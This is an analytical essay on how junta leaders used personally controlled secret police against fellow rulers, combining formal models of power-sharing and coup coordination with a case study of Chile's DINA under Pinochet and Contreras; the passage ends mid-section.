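# Secret police controlled by one junta leader and used against the other members

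## What a junta shares, and what a secret police under one officer is

A junta is a group of military officers who govern a country together after seizing power. It may be a formal council with a president and numbered decrees, or just a few commanders whose agreement the leader needs. In several military governments of the twentieth century, one member of the junta gained a secret police that answered to him alone. He could use it against his fellow rulers as well as the opposition.

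The members of a junta begin as near equals because each commands troops. When the Chilean armed forces took power in September 1973, the army, the navy, the air force and the Carabineros (the national uniformed police) each had a man on the junta. The four were still signing routine business together three years later. The website The Condor Years describes a restricted decree of October 1976 that moved about a million dollars within the navy's budget and carries the names of Augusto Pinochet for the army, José Toribio Merino for the navy, Gustavo Leigh for the air force and César Mendoza for the police.

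The leader of a junta is in a weak position. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014), a review of research on military dictatorship, says that an officer with a few hundred men under him may be able to remove the leader. It also reports that leaders fall more often in military regimes than in other dictatorships, and that fellow officers carry out most of the ousters.

That weakness holds the leader to a bargain. He gives the others offices, money and a say in policy, and they refrain from overthrowing him. Power-sharing, in this sense, means that the leader needs the consent of other rulers, who can remove him if he breaks the bargain. Their ability to remove him is the most important part of the definition. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, require that a deal divide the spoils and also shift power, so that the ruler is worse off if he reneges. A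 minister with a salary, a house and a car, but no means of punishing the ruler, has received what they call a pure spoils transfer. An air force chief with his own squadrons also has a means of punishing the ruler. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models the same relation as one in which the ruling coalition maintains the threat of a coup to try to deter the dictator from grabbing more power.

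Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, argue that a dictator's promise to share is believable when many of his supporters have the weapons to oust him. Their promises to him are less reliable. In an army full of ethnic or personal feuds, a commander can pledge his own loyalty but not that of his subordinates, and a dissident faction may attempt a coup despite any agreement among senior officers. Leaders in this position sometimes widen the ruling committee or build a civilian party to rely on instead. Even a loyal colleague is a worry, because he could use the troops that protect his share to take everything. So even a ruler with no further ambitions has a motive to escape the bargain.

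Control of the security services is one of the terms of that bargain. According to Geddes and colleagues, a leader who wants the other officers to trust him can retire from active duty, which limits his hold over their careers, and can leave the security services to another officer. They summarize political scientist Karen Remmer's comparison of Latin American military governments, which found that the security services tended to stay in the regular chain of command where officers ruled together. A junta leader who takes personal control of a secret police therefore withdraws a concession that made the sharing of power credible.

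Personalization is the wider process in which decisions, appointments and armed force shift from a ruling group to one person. Timoneda and co-authors stress that it can rise or fall during a dictator's time in office. In the extreme case, the ruler is a military strongman, an officer who no longer has to consult the others. Geddes and colleagues describe such men as "made, not born". They usually become strongmen after the coup, through quarrels among officers over who decides what.

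### Secret police, military intelligence and counterweight forces

People use the words "secret police" loosely. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, needed a stricter meaning in order to count such agencies across the world's non-democracies, and theirs is the one to keep in mind from here on. A secret police is an internal security agency, separate from the rest of the security forces, that uses both intelligence work and violence against political opponents. An organization has to meet five conditions before they count it:

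- It targets political opponents and dissidents in order to preserve the existing order.
- No other security agency controls it, and it answers directly to the authoritarian leadership.
- Its members' identities and its operations are secret.
- It specializes in political intelligence and surveillance inside the country.
- It uses violent police methods, such as arbitrary arrest, torture, indefinite detention and disappearances.

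Under a third of the country-years in their data, which run from 1950 to 2018, have an agency that passes.

Military intelligence does not count as a secret police, because it belongs to the armed forces and reports up the chain of command to the head of its own service. Mehrl and Choulis exclude the Soviet GRU because it worked mainly on foreign targets, was part of the military, and had spies planted in it by the KGB, which does count as a secret police, to monitor its officers. The difference matters inside a junta because an air force chief routinely receives air force intelligence reports, but has no such claim on the reports of an agency outside every service's chain of command. He learns what that agency knows only if the officer who controls it chooses to tell him.

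A counterweight force is an armed unit outside the regular army, such as a presidential guard, that a ruler keeps to fight off a coup. It does little intelligence work, and *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate paramilitary units from secret police. A secret police is meant to find plotters while they are still planning, before a counterweight force has to fight rebel troops. Sudan had both. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary unit, massacred protesters in Khartoum in June 2019, while the National Security Service fits the definition of a secret police.

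In practice, a secret police and a loyal armed force often support each other, so it is hard to tell which of them brought a rival down. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Double-Edged Swords*, argue that a dictator can interfere with army promotions more safely if he has first set up a loyal paramilitary force to deter a coup. An officer who retires without resisting may fear the file the secret police keep on him, or the guard regiment stationed nearby.

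### Whom the agency really answers to

One of the five conditions is that an agency must answer to "the authoritarian leadership", but where four men govern, that could mean all of them or one. The reporting line, meaning whom the agency informs and takes orders from in practice, determines which applies. It may differ from the one set out in the agency's founding law.

The June 1974 decree that formally created Chile's secret police, the Dirección de Inteligencia Nacional (DINA), made it "directly subordinate to the Government Junta", in the translation that an American attaché sent home in the Department of Defense's *Official Decree on the Creation of the National Intelligence Directorate* (1974). On paper, then, Merino, Leigh and Mendoza had as much authority over DINA as Pinochet, the junta's president. But Chile's truth commission, which examined the record after civilians had returned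 to government, reported in Archivo Chile's *Violaciones a los derechos humanos cometidas por agentes del Estado* that DINA answered in practice only to the president of the junta, and that it escaped the control of the courts, other branches of the executive, senior officers and the junta itself.

The American embassy had described the same gap at the time. Its August 1977 cable, the State Department's *The DINA/CNI Transformation*, contrasted DINA's legal responsibility to the four-man junta with the "intimate relationship" that its director, Colonel Manuel Contreras, had established with Pinochet. The commission worked years later from testimony, court papers and press archives, while the embassy relied on its own contacts in Santiago, so their agreement lends the account some support. By the time of the cable, the government was replacing DINA with a new agency, the CNI, under a decree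 that tied it to the "Supreme Government", which the embassy's Chilean legal expert took to mean the president. On that reading, the law now matched the practice, but the embassy put little weight on either agency's decree, observing that "decrees can be ignored".

Whom a secret police reports to is mostly a matter of daily routine. Mehrl and Choulis, citing the political scientist Pablo Policzer, note that DINA briefed Pinochet every day while the rest of the junta learned of its work indirectly. Officers with identical rights under the decree could therefore know very different amounts, and those who knew less would be at a disadvantage in any later dispute.

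The other services seem to have understood this early. In July 1974 the attaché who forwarded the decree also reported that the navy, and then the other branches, had been strengthening their own intelligence organizations, mainly to offset DINA's steadily growing influence.

### What it can do to a fellow ruler

An officer to whom the secret police report can use them to watch, intimidate, discredit, arrest or kill another member of the junta.

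Surveillance comes first, because the other methods depend on knowing where a man is vulnerable. The truth commission found that DINA also investigated government officials and members of the armed forces, and that it supervised, approved and vetoed appointments. Geddes and colleagues name Pinochet and Marcos Pérez Jiménez of Venezuela as rulers who used a security service against their own militaries.

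A secret police may intimidate the leader's colleagues without any order, if they believe that it has files on them or that nobody could protect them from it. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Pinochet Regime Declassified* (2024), a collection from a Washington research group, show how quickly that belief took hold in Chile. Eleven weeks after DINA was secretly created, an American air force attaché reported on its ability to intimidate the courts and ministries. A senior Chilean military source had told him that the country had three sources of power: "Pinochet, God and DINA". This is evidence of fear across the state, and only indirectly of fear within the junta.

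The agency can discredit a man by leaking a damaging fact or inventing one. In 1975, DINA agents planted stories in obscure Brazilian and Argentine publications claiming that Chilean leftists who had disappeared had killed one another. The victims of that campaign were civilians and their families, so it shows that DINA could fabricate stories, but not whether anyone used the technique on a junta member.

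Arrest and murder are the most certain methods but also the most dangerous, at least while the target has troops of his own. Geddes and colleagues write that a dictator can use internal security services to murder other members of the ruling elite "if he gains full control over them". But full control of the agency does not give him control of the victim's soldiers. In 1978 Uganda's vice president, General Mustafa Adrisi, was injured in a suspicious car accident. According to Country Studies' *Military Rule Under Amin*, from the Library of Congress, troops loyal to him grew restive, a once-reliable regiment mutinied, and President Idi Amin had to send other units against the mutineers. Whoever caused the accident, the mutiny shows why a ruler might prefer to isolate a colleague before striking at him.

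### Three governments and one question

Chile, Uganda and Ethiopia supply most of the detailed evidence, and they started from different places.

Chile had a formal four-man junta, each member backed by an armed service. DINA operated from late 1973 until August 1977, and Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

Amin came to dominate Uganda's military government early. He commanded an army of some 5,700 men, according to *President Obote overthrown by Military Coup* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1971). After seizing power in January 1971, he gave his council of commanders only an advisory role and replaced the old intelligence agency with the State Research Bureau.

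The Derg, a committee of about a hundred junior officers and enlisted men from units across Ethiopia's armed forces, deposed Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974. By 1977 one of its members, Major Mengistu Haile Mariam, was its undisputed head, and two of its earlier chairmen had died violently.

In all three cases, one officer became dominant and had a security agency at his disposal. Does having such an agency make an officer dominant, or does an officer build the agency once he is dominant?

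There is a good case for the first answer. Geddes and colleagues argue that control of internal security gives the dictator an advantage in both information and the capacity for violence, making it less likely that the others can oust or constrain him. The historian Mario Amorós argues in *La DINA, el puño de Pinochet*, published by Rebelión, that DINA played an important and often forgotten part in consolidating Pinochet's position at the head of the regime. He draws on a 1997 court filing by Contreras, who by then had his own reasons to stress how closely he had served Pinochet.

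Mehrl and colleagues find in their data that rulers who have already concentrated more power in their own hands are more likely to found a secret police, and suggest that this is because weakened colleagues cannot stop them. This supports the second answer, but both could be true of the same man if an officer slightly ahead of his peers founds an agency that then puts him far ahead.

The effect of a secret police on its ruler's power is hard to isolate, partly because rulers have other tools that may explain their dominance. Pinochet remained on active duty and so controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years, which on its own would have given him a loyal army. Amin's troops began mass executions of Acholi and Langi soldiers, whom he suspected of loyalty to his predecessor, almost as soon as he took over. Another difficulty is that Remmer treats personal control of the security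 forces as a sign of concentrated power, so a ruler with his own secret police counts as more of a strongman by definition, whatever the agency did for him.

The most helpful evidence is the order of events, along with some record of who did what. In Uganda the signs point to early dominance by one officer. Keesing's Record of World Events notes that Lieutenant-Colonel Valentine Ocima, secretary to the Defence Council and acting security officer, lost his posts on 19 July 1971, less than six months after the coup. In Chile the agency came while the junta's agreement to share power was still new. On 12 November 1973, two months after the junta took power, the officer who would run DINA presented a full plan for it to the heads of the government and the armed forces. They approved it, and every service, including the air force and the navy, sent men to staff it.

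## Theory: how one-sided information weakens the other rulers

A secret police controlled by a junta's leader weakens the threat from the other members that holds him to his bargain with them. Geddes and colleagues attribute two advantages to it, information and the capacity for violence. A presidential guard could also supply the violence, so the distinctive contribution of a secret police is information, which the leader can use to decide which colleague to arrest and when.

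This is a claim about odds, since even a well-informed leader can fall. Geddes and colleagues hold that a dictator can never fully control his army and that military coups are the most common way dictators are overthrown. They also observe that internal security services direct much of their effort at high-ranking and mid-level members of the regime. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, gives a reason for a ruler to want this. He needs credible information about what the elite intend, and a general planning a coup will try to look loyal.

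At the extreme, the leader has an information monopoly, in which he alone has access to what the others say, plan and own, while they know little about him. He may instead have a weaker advantage, in which he can watch them but cannot hide his own affairs. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, classifies Chile's security apparatus between 1973 and 1977 as fragmented because the DINA worked alongside the army, air force, navy and Carabineros with no authority coordinating them. The other commanders still had their own intelligence officers, so Pinochet had a large advantage but not a monopoly.

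### Small gains, unclear signs and one drastic remedy

Svolik published a model in 2009 of how a leader escapes his colleagues' control, and returned to the subject in his 2012 book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. In the model, a leader shares power with a ruling coalition and uses his position to take a little more than they agreed. He might put a friend in command of a garrison near the capital, or divert part of a budget. His colleagues see only ambiguous signs, since a new garrison commander could also be a routine rotation. If they decide that he is cheating, they can attempt a coup, but it may fail and they may be killed.

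Because their evidence is poor and a coup is risky, the other junta members tolerate the leader's small gains in power, and each gain makes a later coup less likely to succeed. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute this result to imperfect information about the dictator's actions and the lack of anyone who could enforce his promises. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the leader's colleagues can still credibly threaten a coup, and "established" once he has too much power for them to do so.

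A secret police helps the leader at each of these points. It is a hidden gain because its staff and operations are secret, so the other officers cannot count its men as they could count tanks. It also makes a coup more likely to fail and the consequences of failure worse.

Here is an invented example of how the secret police can make warning signs less informative. Suppose the other officers think there is a 20% chance that the leader is building up his own position. Odd transfers of command occur 60% of the time when he is and 30% of the time when he is not, so seeing one should raise their estimate to 33%. Now suppose the secret police find out which transfers would alarm the others, and the leader avoids most of those, so that odd transfers occur only 35% of the time when he is grabbing power. Seeing one now raises their estimate to only 23%. If the officers would risk a coup at 30%, they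 would act in the first case but not in the second.

Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, object that many steps toward personal rule, such as appointing loyalists or creating paramilitary units, are highly noticeable to the elite. That seems right, and it also applies to founding a secret police, at least where the other officers have to approve it. But those officers do not see the reports the agency later produces or what the leader does with them, so secrecy probably matters more for using the agency than for founding it.

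### When a threat of rebellion is believable

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) work out how good a rival's offer has to be before a ruler's allies will rebel. An ally who stays with the ruler receives a benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who joins a challenger receives the challenger's offer, minus a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a fraction *f* of the allies join it. Because nobody can openly discuss alternatives to the ruler, each ally hears of the offer through his own channel and judges it with some error.

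An ally who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether his estimate of the offer is higher or lower than everyone else's, so every proportion of joiners seems equally likely to him. He therefore puts the chance that too few will join at *f*. On average, staying is worth *f* × *b* to him, and joining is worth the offer minus *f* × *r*. These are equal when the offer is *f* × (*b* + *r*), and he rebels only if the offer is higher.

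The fraction *f* depends on how much power the ruler himself has. Boix and Svolik assume that governing requires some majority of all the power in the country, and that the ruler recruits just enough allies to reach it. A stronger ruler needs fewer allies, and a larger fraction of them must defect before the defectors can govern without him. The table applies Boix and Svolik's formulas to a country where governing requires 60% of all power and each ally currently receives a benefit of 1.

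| Leader's own share of power | Fraction of allies who must defect | Offer needed if failure costs 1 | Offer needed if failure costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 67% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 35% | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

A challenger to the weakest leader only has to offer officers more than they already receive. Against the strongest leader, with the harsher punishment, he must offer more than three times as much. A secret police moves a leader down the table by adding to his power. It also moves him to the right by helping him identify plotters, since he can't punish those he can't identify.

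In Boix and Svolik's equations, wider disagreement among the allies' private estimates of the offer makes a rebellion less likely to succeed when more than half of them must defect, and more likely when fewer than half must. So a leader who stops his colleagues from talking frankly gains from their confusion only if he is already strong enough that a rebellion needs more than half of them.

In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler can also lie about how much there is to share. Colleagues who receive nothing cannot tell whether the year was bad or the ruler cheated, and may rebel against a ruler who was honest. A council that reviews the budget therefore benefits both sides. How much it helps depends on whether the colleagues could still win a rebellion. Suppose that eight years in ten are good, that the colleagues' combined share is 40%, and that a rebellion against a ruler who pays nothing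 succeeds half the time. By their formulas, he will share honestly only if he values next year's spoils at 67% or more of this year's, or 62.5% where a council can check the books. If a secret police cuts the rebels' chance to one in ten, those thresholds rise to 91% and 89%. The council still sees the accounts, but its members can do very little about what they learn.

The Soviet Politburo is one example. Its formal rules stayed essentially the same after the purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now decided who attended and when, and he held informal meetings, often late at night, that left no record. When his health declined and he was more often away from Moscow, the others began to meet regularly without him, 39 times in 1950 and 42 times in 1952, with clear rules on membership and agendas.

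### Whether one man could win without knowing more

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, a 2009 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, continues work they began with a 2008 model of coalitions, which Gehlbach and colleagues summarize. In that model, no member has private information, and everyone knows how much power each member has. Any group can expel the rest if it is stronger than they are. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, but they cannot make binding promises not to expel one another later.

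In a junta of two, the stronger member expels the weaker. In a junta of three whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, nobody is expelled. The officers with 3 and 4 could together expel the one with 5, but the officer with 3 refuses because the officer with 4 would then expel him. So a junta can be stable without institutions or trust. If a fourth officer with power 10 joins, the original three use their combined power of 12 to expel him, because he is stronger than any two of them and would end up ruling alone if he stayed.

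In this model, a member who is stronger than all the others combined can rule alone without an information advantage. An information advantage also does not guarantee personal rule. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that the officer with a strength of 10 corresponds to Lavrentii Beria. Beria ran the security police, but the rest of the Politburo eliminated him after Stalin's death.

But the model assumes that the three weaker men can find one another, agree and act without anyone giving them away. If the officer with 10 arrests any one of them by surprise before they agree, the remaining two have at most 9 between them and he can expel both. A surprise arrest would also upset the stable junta of 3, 4 and 5. If the officer with 4 has the secret police and arrests the officer with 5, only the officer with 3 is left to oppose him, and the second-strongest man ends up ruling alone. An information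 advantage therefore matters a great deal where several officers would have to combine to stop one man, as in most young juntas, but a man who already outweighs all the others combined doesn't need it.

### The plotter's calculation

Officers have to talk to each other before they can act together. Suppose a plotter needs five colleagues and must sound out each one, and each independently reports him with probability *p*. The plot stays hidden only if all five keep quiet, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^5. That probability is 77% if *p* = 0.05 and 24% if *p* = 0.25.

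A coup is a bad bet unless success is very likely, so a 77% chance of secrecy may not be enough. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models the value of joining a coup as the chance of success times the gain, minus the chance of failure times the loss. If an officer thinks failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, he needs a 75% chance of success to break even. The risk of betrayal alone lowers his chance to 77%. If the coup, once launched, would succeed four times in five, his overall chance is 62%, and he stays silent. He makes this calculation before speaking to anyone, because the first conversation is worth its risk only if the other four are likely to follow. One informer among every twenty officers can be enough to prevent that conversation.

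A plotter acts on his own estimate of *p*, which a secret police with a fearsome reputation can raise without recruiting anybody. The man he approaches cannot tell a real plotter from an agent testing his loyalty, and if it is a test, keeping quiet about it may itself be an offense. Some officers who have no wish to inform will therefore report the conversation to protect themselves, so *p* can be much higher than the share of officers working for the agency.

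The five may not decide independently, because officers in the same army tend to have the same grievances. Suppose that half the time the army is so angry that nobody would report a plot, and half the time it is so frightened that each man would report one with probability 0.5. The average *p* is still 0.25, but the plot now stays hidden 52% of the time instead of 24%. A leader should therefore worry most about grievances that the officer corps shares, such as unpaid wages or a lost war. Plotters also choose whom to approach, and begin with friends, who are probably less likely to report them.

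The five-colleague calculation also leaves out factors that work against the plotter. If agents follow one of the five, they may find the other four. If each of the five confides in one aide, ten people know, and at *p* = 0.05 the chance of secrecy falls to 60%. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used similar reasoning on supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing, and concluded that those with a thousand or more participants quickly become untenable. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) argued that without its flawed equations the paper contains only a standard probability curve. The five-colleague calculation needs only that curve, but it leaves out time, and a plot that takes six months gives each man that long to change his mind.

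Officers can reduce the risk by hinting at discontent instead of asking about it directly. *Public Communication can Facilitate Low-Risk Coordination under Surveillance* (2021) models people who signal how content they are through messages that others may misread. They can send a message to each neighbor separately or announce it to all of them at once. As the title indicates, announcing it can let them coordinate at low risk. In a junta, the equivalent might be a complaint about prices in a full council meeting. Such a complaint is hard to report as treason and every member hears it at once, so a leader has reason to meet his colleagues one at a time.

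### Choosing a target and dividing the rest

The secret police can also tell the leader whom to isolate first. In the junta of 3, 4, 5 and 10, removing any one of the three weaker men is enough, so the strongest can choose the one with the fewest friends or the most embarrassing debts. He would do well to pick someone whose removal the other two would accept.

The leader who controls the secret police can also turn the others against each other. In *Ruling the Ruling Coalition*, Luo and Rozenas (2023) model a ruler who chooses how to distribute information inside his own coalition. Collective bodies such as a cabinet give all members the same information, which keeps his risk of removal low but gives him few chances to take more power. He can create more chances by giving members different information, which divides them, but he then risks losing everything.

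Secret police files help the leader keep his colleagues divided. He can show an admiral a file in which a general appears to promise the admiral's job to someone else. The file might be accurate but selective, or it might be forged. The admiral cannot check its sources, and if he asks the general about it, he risks having an informer report the conversation. Even if he suspects a forgery, he has to wonder what the general has read about him. Timoneda and colleagues cite an argument by Geddes and her co-authors that a leader whose colleagues are divided can bargain with each separately and so give them less in return for their support.

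Early warning is valuable because a rival needs time to gather support. In the model by Baker and colleagues, the weakest regimes always fall, the strongest survive any attack, and the outcome for those in between depends on how many people join the attack. A leader in that middle range could save himself by arresting an organizer who has won over two of five garrisons, but the same arrest might come too late once the organizer has won over four.

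### Why the other officers consent

One reason officers approve such an agency, even if they can foresee these dangers, is that they share an enemy. Men who have just overthrown a government expect its supporters to fight back, and they want somebody to find those supporters. Greitens argues that rulers have to choose between organizing internal security against coups and organizing it against popular unrest, because the first calls for fragmented agencies and the second for a unified one. She finds that a unified apparatus is much better at gathering intelligence on citizens. Officers who fear the public more than each other therefore have a sound reason to want one strong agency, although it can easily be used against them later.

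A decree that puts the secret police under the whole junta, as the DINA's did, can also reassure the other members. It lets each of them believe that he shares control, and he may take some time to notice that the briefings go to someone else.

Svolik's argument about gradual change also applies. A new agency has few men and no files, so an officer who objects to it starts a quarrel over a danger that may never arise. By the time the danger is obvious, objecting is risky. Each officer may also hope that another will take the risk.

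Some junta members may even expect to benefit from one leader's control of the secret police. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) is a formal study of how secure a ruler's supporters feel in their positions, both under him and after a coup. A supporter can be better off when his position under the ruler is nearly as uncertain as it would be after a coup, because the ruler then has to concede more to keep him. This holds only if the supporter isn't purged, and every officer who consents to the arrangement presumably thinks he won't be.

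### Whether surveillance provokes the coup

One objection is that spying on armed men gives them a reason to strike first. Svolik himself, as quoted by Timoneda and colleagues, writes that members of a ruling coalition who suspect that the dictator is strengthening his position at their expense "may stage a coup d'état in order to stop him". An officer who discovers that his telephone is tapped has strong grounds for that suspicion. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* also supports the objection, since a ruler there survives more easily when his supporters feel surer of their places under him than they would after a coup. Fear of a purge removes that difference, and he has to pay more to make up for it.

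Surveillance may also make discontent harder to see. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* examines the economist Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression makes a ruler less secure by reducing information about discontent. If every officer acts loyal, the ruler must either move against a threat that may not exist or hold back and risk missing a real one. Arresting a loyal general would frighten the others into considering a coup. The leader also faces an agency problem, because he must trust the men who do the watching and they may turn on him.

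Surveillance makes a coup more attractive but also harder to organize. Baker and colleagues distinguish the desirability of overthrow from its feasibility. Suppose an army has 100 officers who would each like to lead a plot, and *p* is 0.05. About 77 of their plots would stay hidden. If a secret police doubles the number of would-be plotters to 200 but raises *p* to 0.25, only about 47 plots would stay hidden. The number of willing officers would have to more than triple from the original 100 for the leader to face more hidden plots than before.

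That calculation assumes that plotters still need five colleagues, but they may adapt by recruiting fewer. At *p* = 0.25, a plot with a single confidant stays hidden 75% of the time, almost as often as a five-man plot under light surveillance. Two men are unlikely to seize a capital, but they could kill the leader. An officer who commands his own troops may not need many partners either. The leader is probably most vulnerable just after founding the agency, when his colleagues have been warned of his intentions but the informers are not yet in place.

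A failed coup can leave the leader stronger. Timoneda and colleagues point out that about half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed, and that a failed attempt shows the leader who is disloyal and makes the remaining officers less willing to challenge him. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first governed through a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve officers. After some of its members joined a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five, and he abolished it in 1977. Provoking a coup on purpose would still be too risky for a sensible leader, because about half of attempts succeed.

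It is hard to tell which effect is larger from the number of coups alone. Baker and colleagues note that coup attempts have become rarer, while the share that succeeds has stayed fairly stable. Stronger regimes could explain the decline, but so could smaller gains from a coup or changes in what plotters know. If a ruler founds a secret police and then faces fewer coups, he may have frightened his colleagues, or they may have had less reason to remove him.

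## Chile: documents and testimony on the DINA, 1973–1977

If the theory is right, a junta leader with his own secret police should know things his colleagues don't and be able to deal with them one at a time. The evidence from Chile allows a partial check. The DINA's files are missing, but the American government has declassified many of its reports from Santiago, former agents have testified in court, and in 2005 a judge questioned Pinochet and the DINA's former chief in the same room.

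Colonel Manuel Contreras, the DINA's chief, had studied under Pinochet at the military academy. According to Remember-Chile's *Manuel Contreras and the Birth of DINA*, adapted from a chapter of a 1980 book by John Dinges and Saul Landau, the two became close friends, and Pinochet was godfather to one of Contreras's children. In the transcript printed in Cossio (2005), *Pinochet-Contreras Cross Examination*, Contreras told the judge that he had worked out how to organize a national intelligence office while teaching at the War Academy, where Pinochet was assistant director, and that Pinochet remembered the study after the coup. Pinochet replied that he did not recall this but that it was quite possible.

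### The law and the delegate

In the days after the coup, Pinochet told the newspaper *La Segunda* that the four members had a gentlemen's agreement to take turns leading the junta. Merino would follow him, then Leigh, then Mendoza. The rotation never happened. Within fifteen months Pinochet was president of the republic, and authority over the DINA had moved with him to that office. *La DINA* (Amorós, 2009) is the source for Pinochet's statement and most of the dates below. The entry for February 1974 comes from an American attaché's report, the Department of Defense's *DINA & CECIFA, Internal Conflicts and the Treatment of Detainees* (1974).

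| Date | Event | Authority over the DINA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1973 | The junta approves Contreras's plan | The junta |
| 13 November 1973 | Contreras becomes "delegate of the president of the junta" | Pinochet |
| 5 January 1974 | Pinochet tells all army units, in a secret memorandum, to cooperate with the DINA | "Exclusively" the junta |
| February 1974 | A Chilean informant describes the chain of command to the attaché | Pinochet, "contrary to original plans" |
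| 18 June 1974 | The official gazette publishes Decree Law 521 | The junta |
| 27 June 1974 | Pinochet takes office as Supreme Chief of the Nation under Decree Law 527 | Disputed |
| December 1974 | Decree Law 806 makes Pinochet President of the Republic | Disputed |

Documents meant for a wide readership named the junta, but the one that gave Contreras his post named Pinochet. Article 2 of Decree Law 521 required the government to appoint the director by formal decree. Contreras told Chile's Supreme Court in 1997 that nobody had ever issued one, and that the only paper putting him in charge was the one of 13 November. In 2005 he showed Pinochet a certificate in which Pinochet, as president of the junta, named him his delegate to public agencies. Pinochet answered that it only obliged those agencies to help. Contreras said that in the army an official delegate represents the chief. Contreras's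 reading seems stronger. If he ran the DINA on Pinochet's written authority, Pinochet could dismiss him by withdrawing it, and the other three junta members had no similar power.

The gazette published the decree's first eight articles and left the last three for a restricted edition. Article 8 let DINA agents make searches and arrests while investigating illegal weapons. Article 10, which was secret, allowed the junta to use the DINA for searches and arrests under a state of siege. Article 11, also secret, made the agency the legal successor of the DINA commission that had existed since November. According to Remember-Chile, the secret articles went further, putting every other intelligence service under the DINA and giving its agents unlimited power to raid houses and hold people without charge. Article 10, as Amorós quotes it, is narrower, because the junta had to order the searches and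 arrests. Chile's truth commission concluded that in practice the DINA always went beyond the powers the emergency laws gave it.

Contreras and Pinochet also disagreed about what Decree Law 527 had done. Contreras argued that the DINA came under the junta only because the junta was then the executive branch, so the agency passed to Pinochet along with executive power in late June 1974. By that argument, the other commanders' legal authority over the DINA lasted nine days after the gazette appeared. Pinochet pointed to the text of Decree Law 521, which still named the junta.

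*Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, by the political scientist Robert Barros, helps make sense of the two positions. Barros read verbatim transcripts of the junta's sessions and describes how its members fought in 1974 and 1975 over rules for sharing power. Pinochet got the presidency, but lawmaking stayed with the junta, which had to decide unanimously, so each of the other three commanders could block a law. That veto was much less useful against an executive agency that worked in secret, because a commander could not object to an arrest he had not been told about.

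### Who heard what from Contreras

American officials concluded early that Contreras worked only for Pinochet. When the attaché asked his informant in February 1974 why the DINA had ended up under Pinochet, the informant said this was too sensitive to discuss "even with you". In April 1975 another attaché, Captain J. R. Switzer, wrote that the junta members apparently could not influence Pinochet's decisions about the agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency, as quoted by the National Security Archive, reported that Contreras "has reported exclusively to, and received orders only from President Pinochet". According to a CIA analysis, he was unlikely to act without his superior's knowledge and approval.

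These reports are probably not independent. The February informant had a stake in CECIFA, the armed forces' counterintelligence center, and opposed the DINA. The attaché noted both facts but rated him generally accurate. Officers in rival services had reason to describe the DINA as Pinochet's private instrument, and they were the most willing to talk to Americans about it.

Former agents testified that the DINA answered to Pinochet, but their motives differed. Samuel Fuenzalida, a conscript who served in the DINA until 1975, swore in 1987 that all its agents knew they worked for Pinochet. He could vouch for what agents believed, but hardly for what went on in Pinochet's office. Ricardo Lawrence, a police officer who took part in DINA interrogations, told a court that the agency stood outside the military hierarchy and that Contreras reported only to Pinochet. Lawrence has admitted his part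 in a campaign of torture and killing, so he gains something by blaming his superiors.

The most famous line about the DINA, Pinochet's "La DINA soy yo" ("I am the DINA"), comes from General Augusto Lutz. In September 1974, when Lutz was governing the far-southern region of Punta Arenas, he attended a meeting of the army's generals at which someone raised the agency's conduct, and Pinochet ended the discussion with those words. Lutz told his daughter, María Olga Lutz, who told Baltasar Garzón, the Spanish judge investigating the dictatorship, in November 1998. Pinochet's exact words are uncertain because the quotation reached a court second-hand, after 24 years, from a family with cause to resent him. The setting is more informative than the phrase, because he was speaking to the army's generals, who were his subordinates. As María Olga Lutz understood it, he was telling them not to ask for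 explanations.

According to the historian Kevin Ginter, cited in *Chilean Intelligence after Pinochet* (Matei and de Castro García, 2017), Contreras met Pinochet every morning at 7:30 to brief him on coming operations.

Judge Víctor Montiglio, who was investigating the false press stories of 1975 about Chileans who had disappeared, brought Pinochet and Contreras together at a military club in Santiago on 18 November 2005. Pinochet, then 89, wanted responsibility to rest with the junta or with Contreras, while Contreras, already convicted of one murder, wanted it to rest with Pinochet. Pinochet said that he had never been the DINA's direct chief. Contreras said that he had answered exclusively to Pinochet. He explained that he informed Pinochet in person or through a daily written bulletin, and that the other members of the junta also received the bulletin but he spoke to them in person only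 in exceptional cases, when they called him.

Pinochet said he did not remember well but thought this was right. He said Contreras had informed him personally and had sent the others the bulletin to avoid repeating everything to each of them.

These statements are the best evidence on the reporting line, because each man conceded something that hurt him. Pinochet would have been safer claiming that he learned no more than Merino, Leigh and Mendoza, and Contreras would have had a simpler defense if he had said that only Pinochet heard anything. Neither man is a good witness on other points. In the same session, Pinochet withdrew an earlier claim that he had dismissed Contreras over an offer to deposit money abroad, and blamed his failing memory. He also denied knowing about the DINA's activities, but Lawrence testified that Pinochet talked with Communist Party leaders whom the DINA was holding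 at a house in the mountains near Santiago.

### What a daily bulletin does to a monopoly

If the other three junta members received a daily bulletin from the DINA, Pinochet was not the only one who saw its intelligence. But he also had a private briefing, and that difference could still have been decisive because Contreras chose what went into both the briefing and the bulletin.

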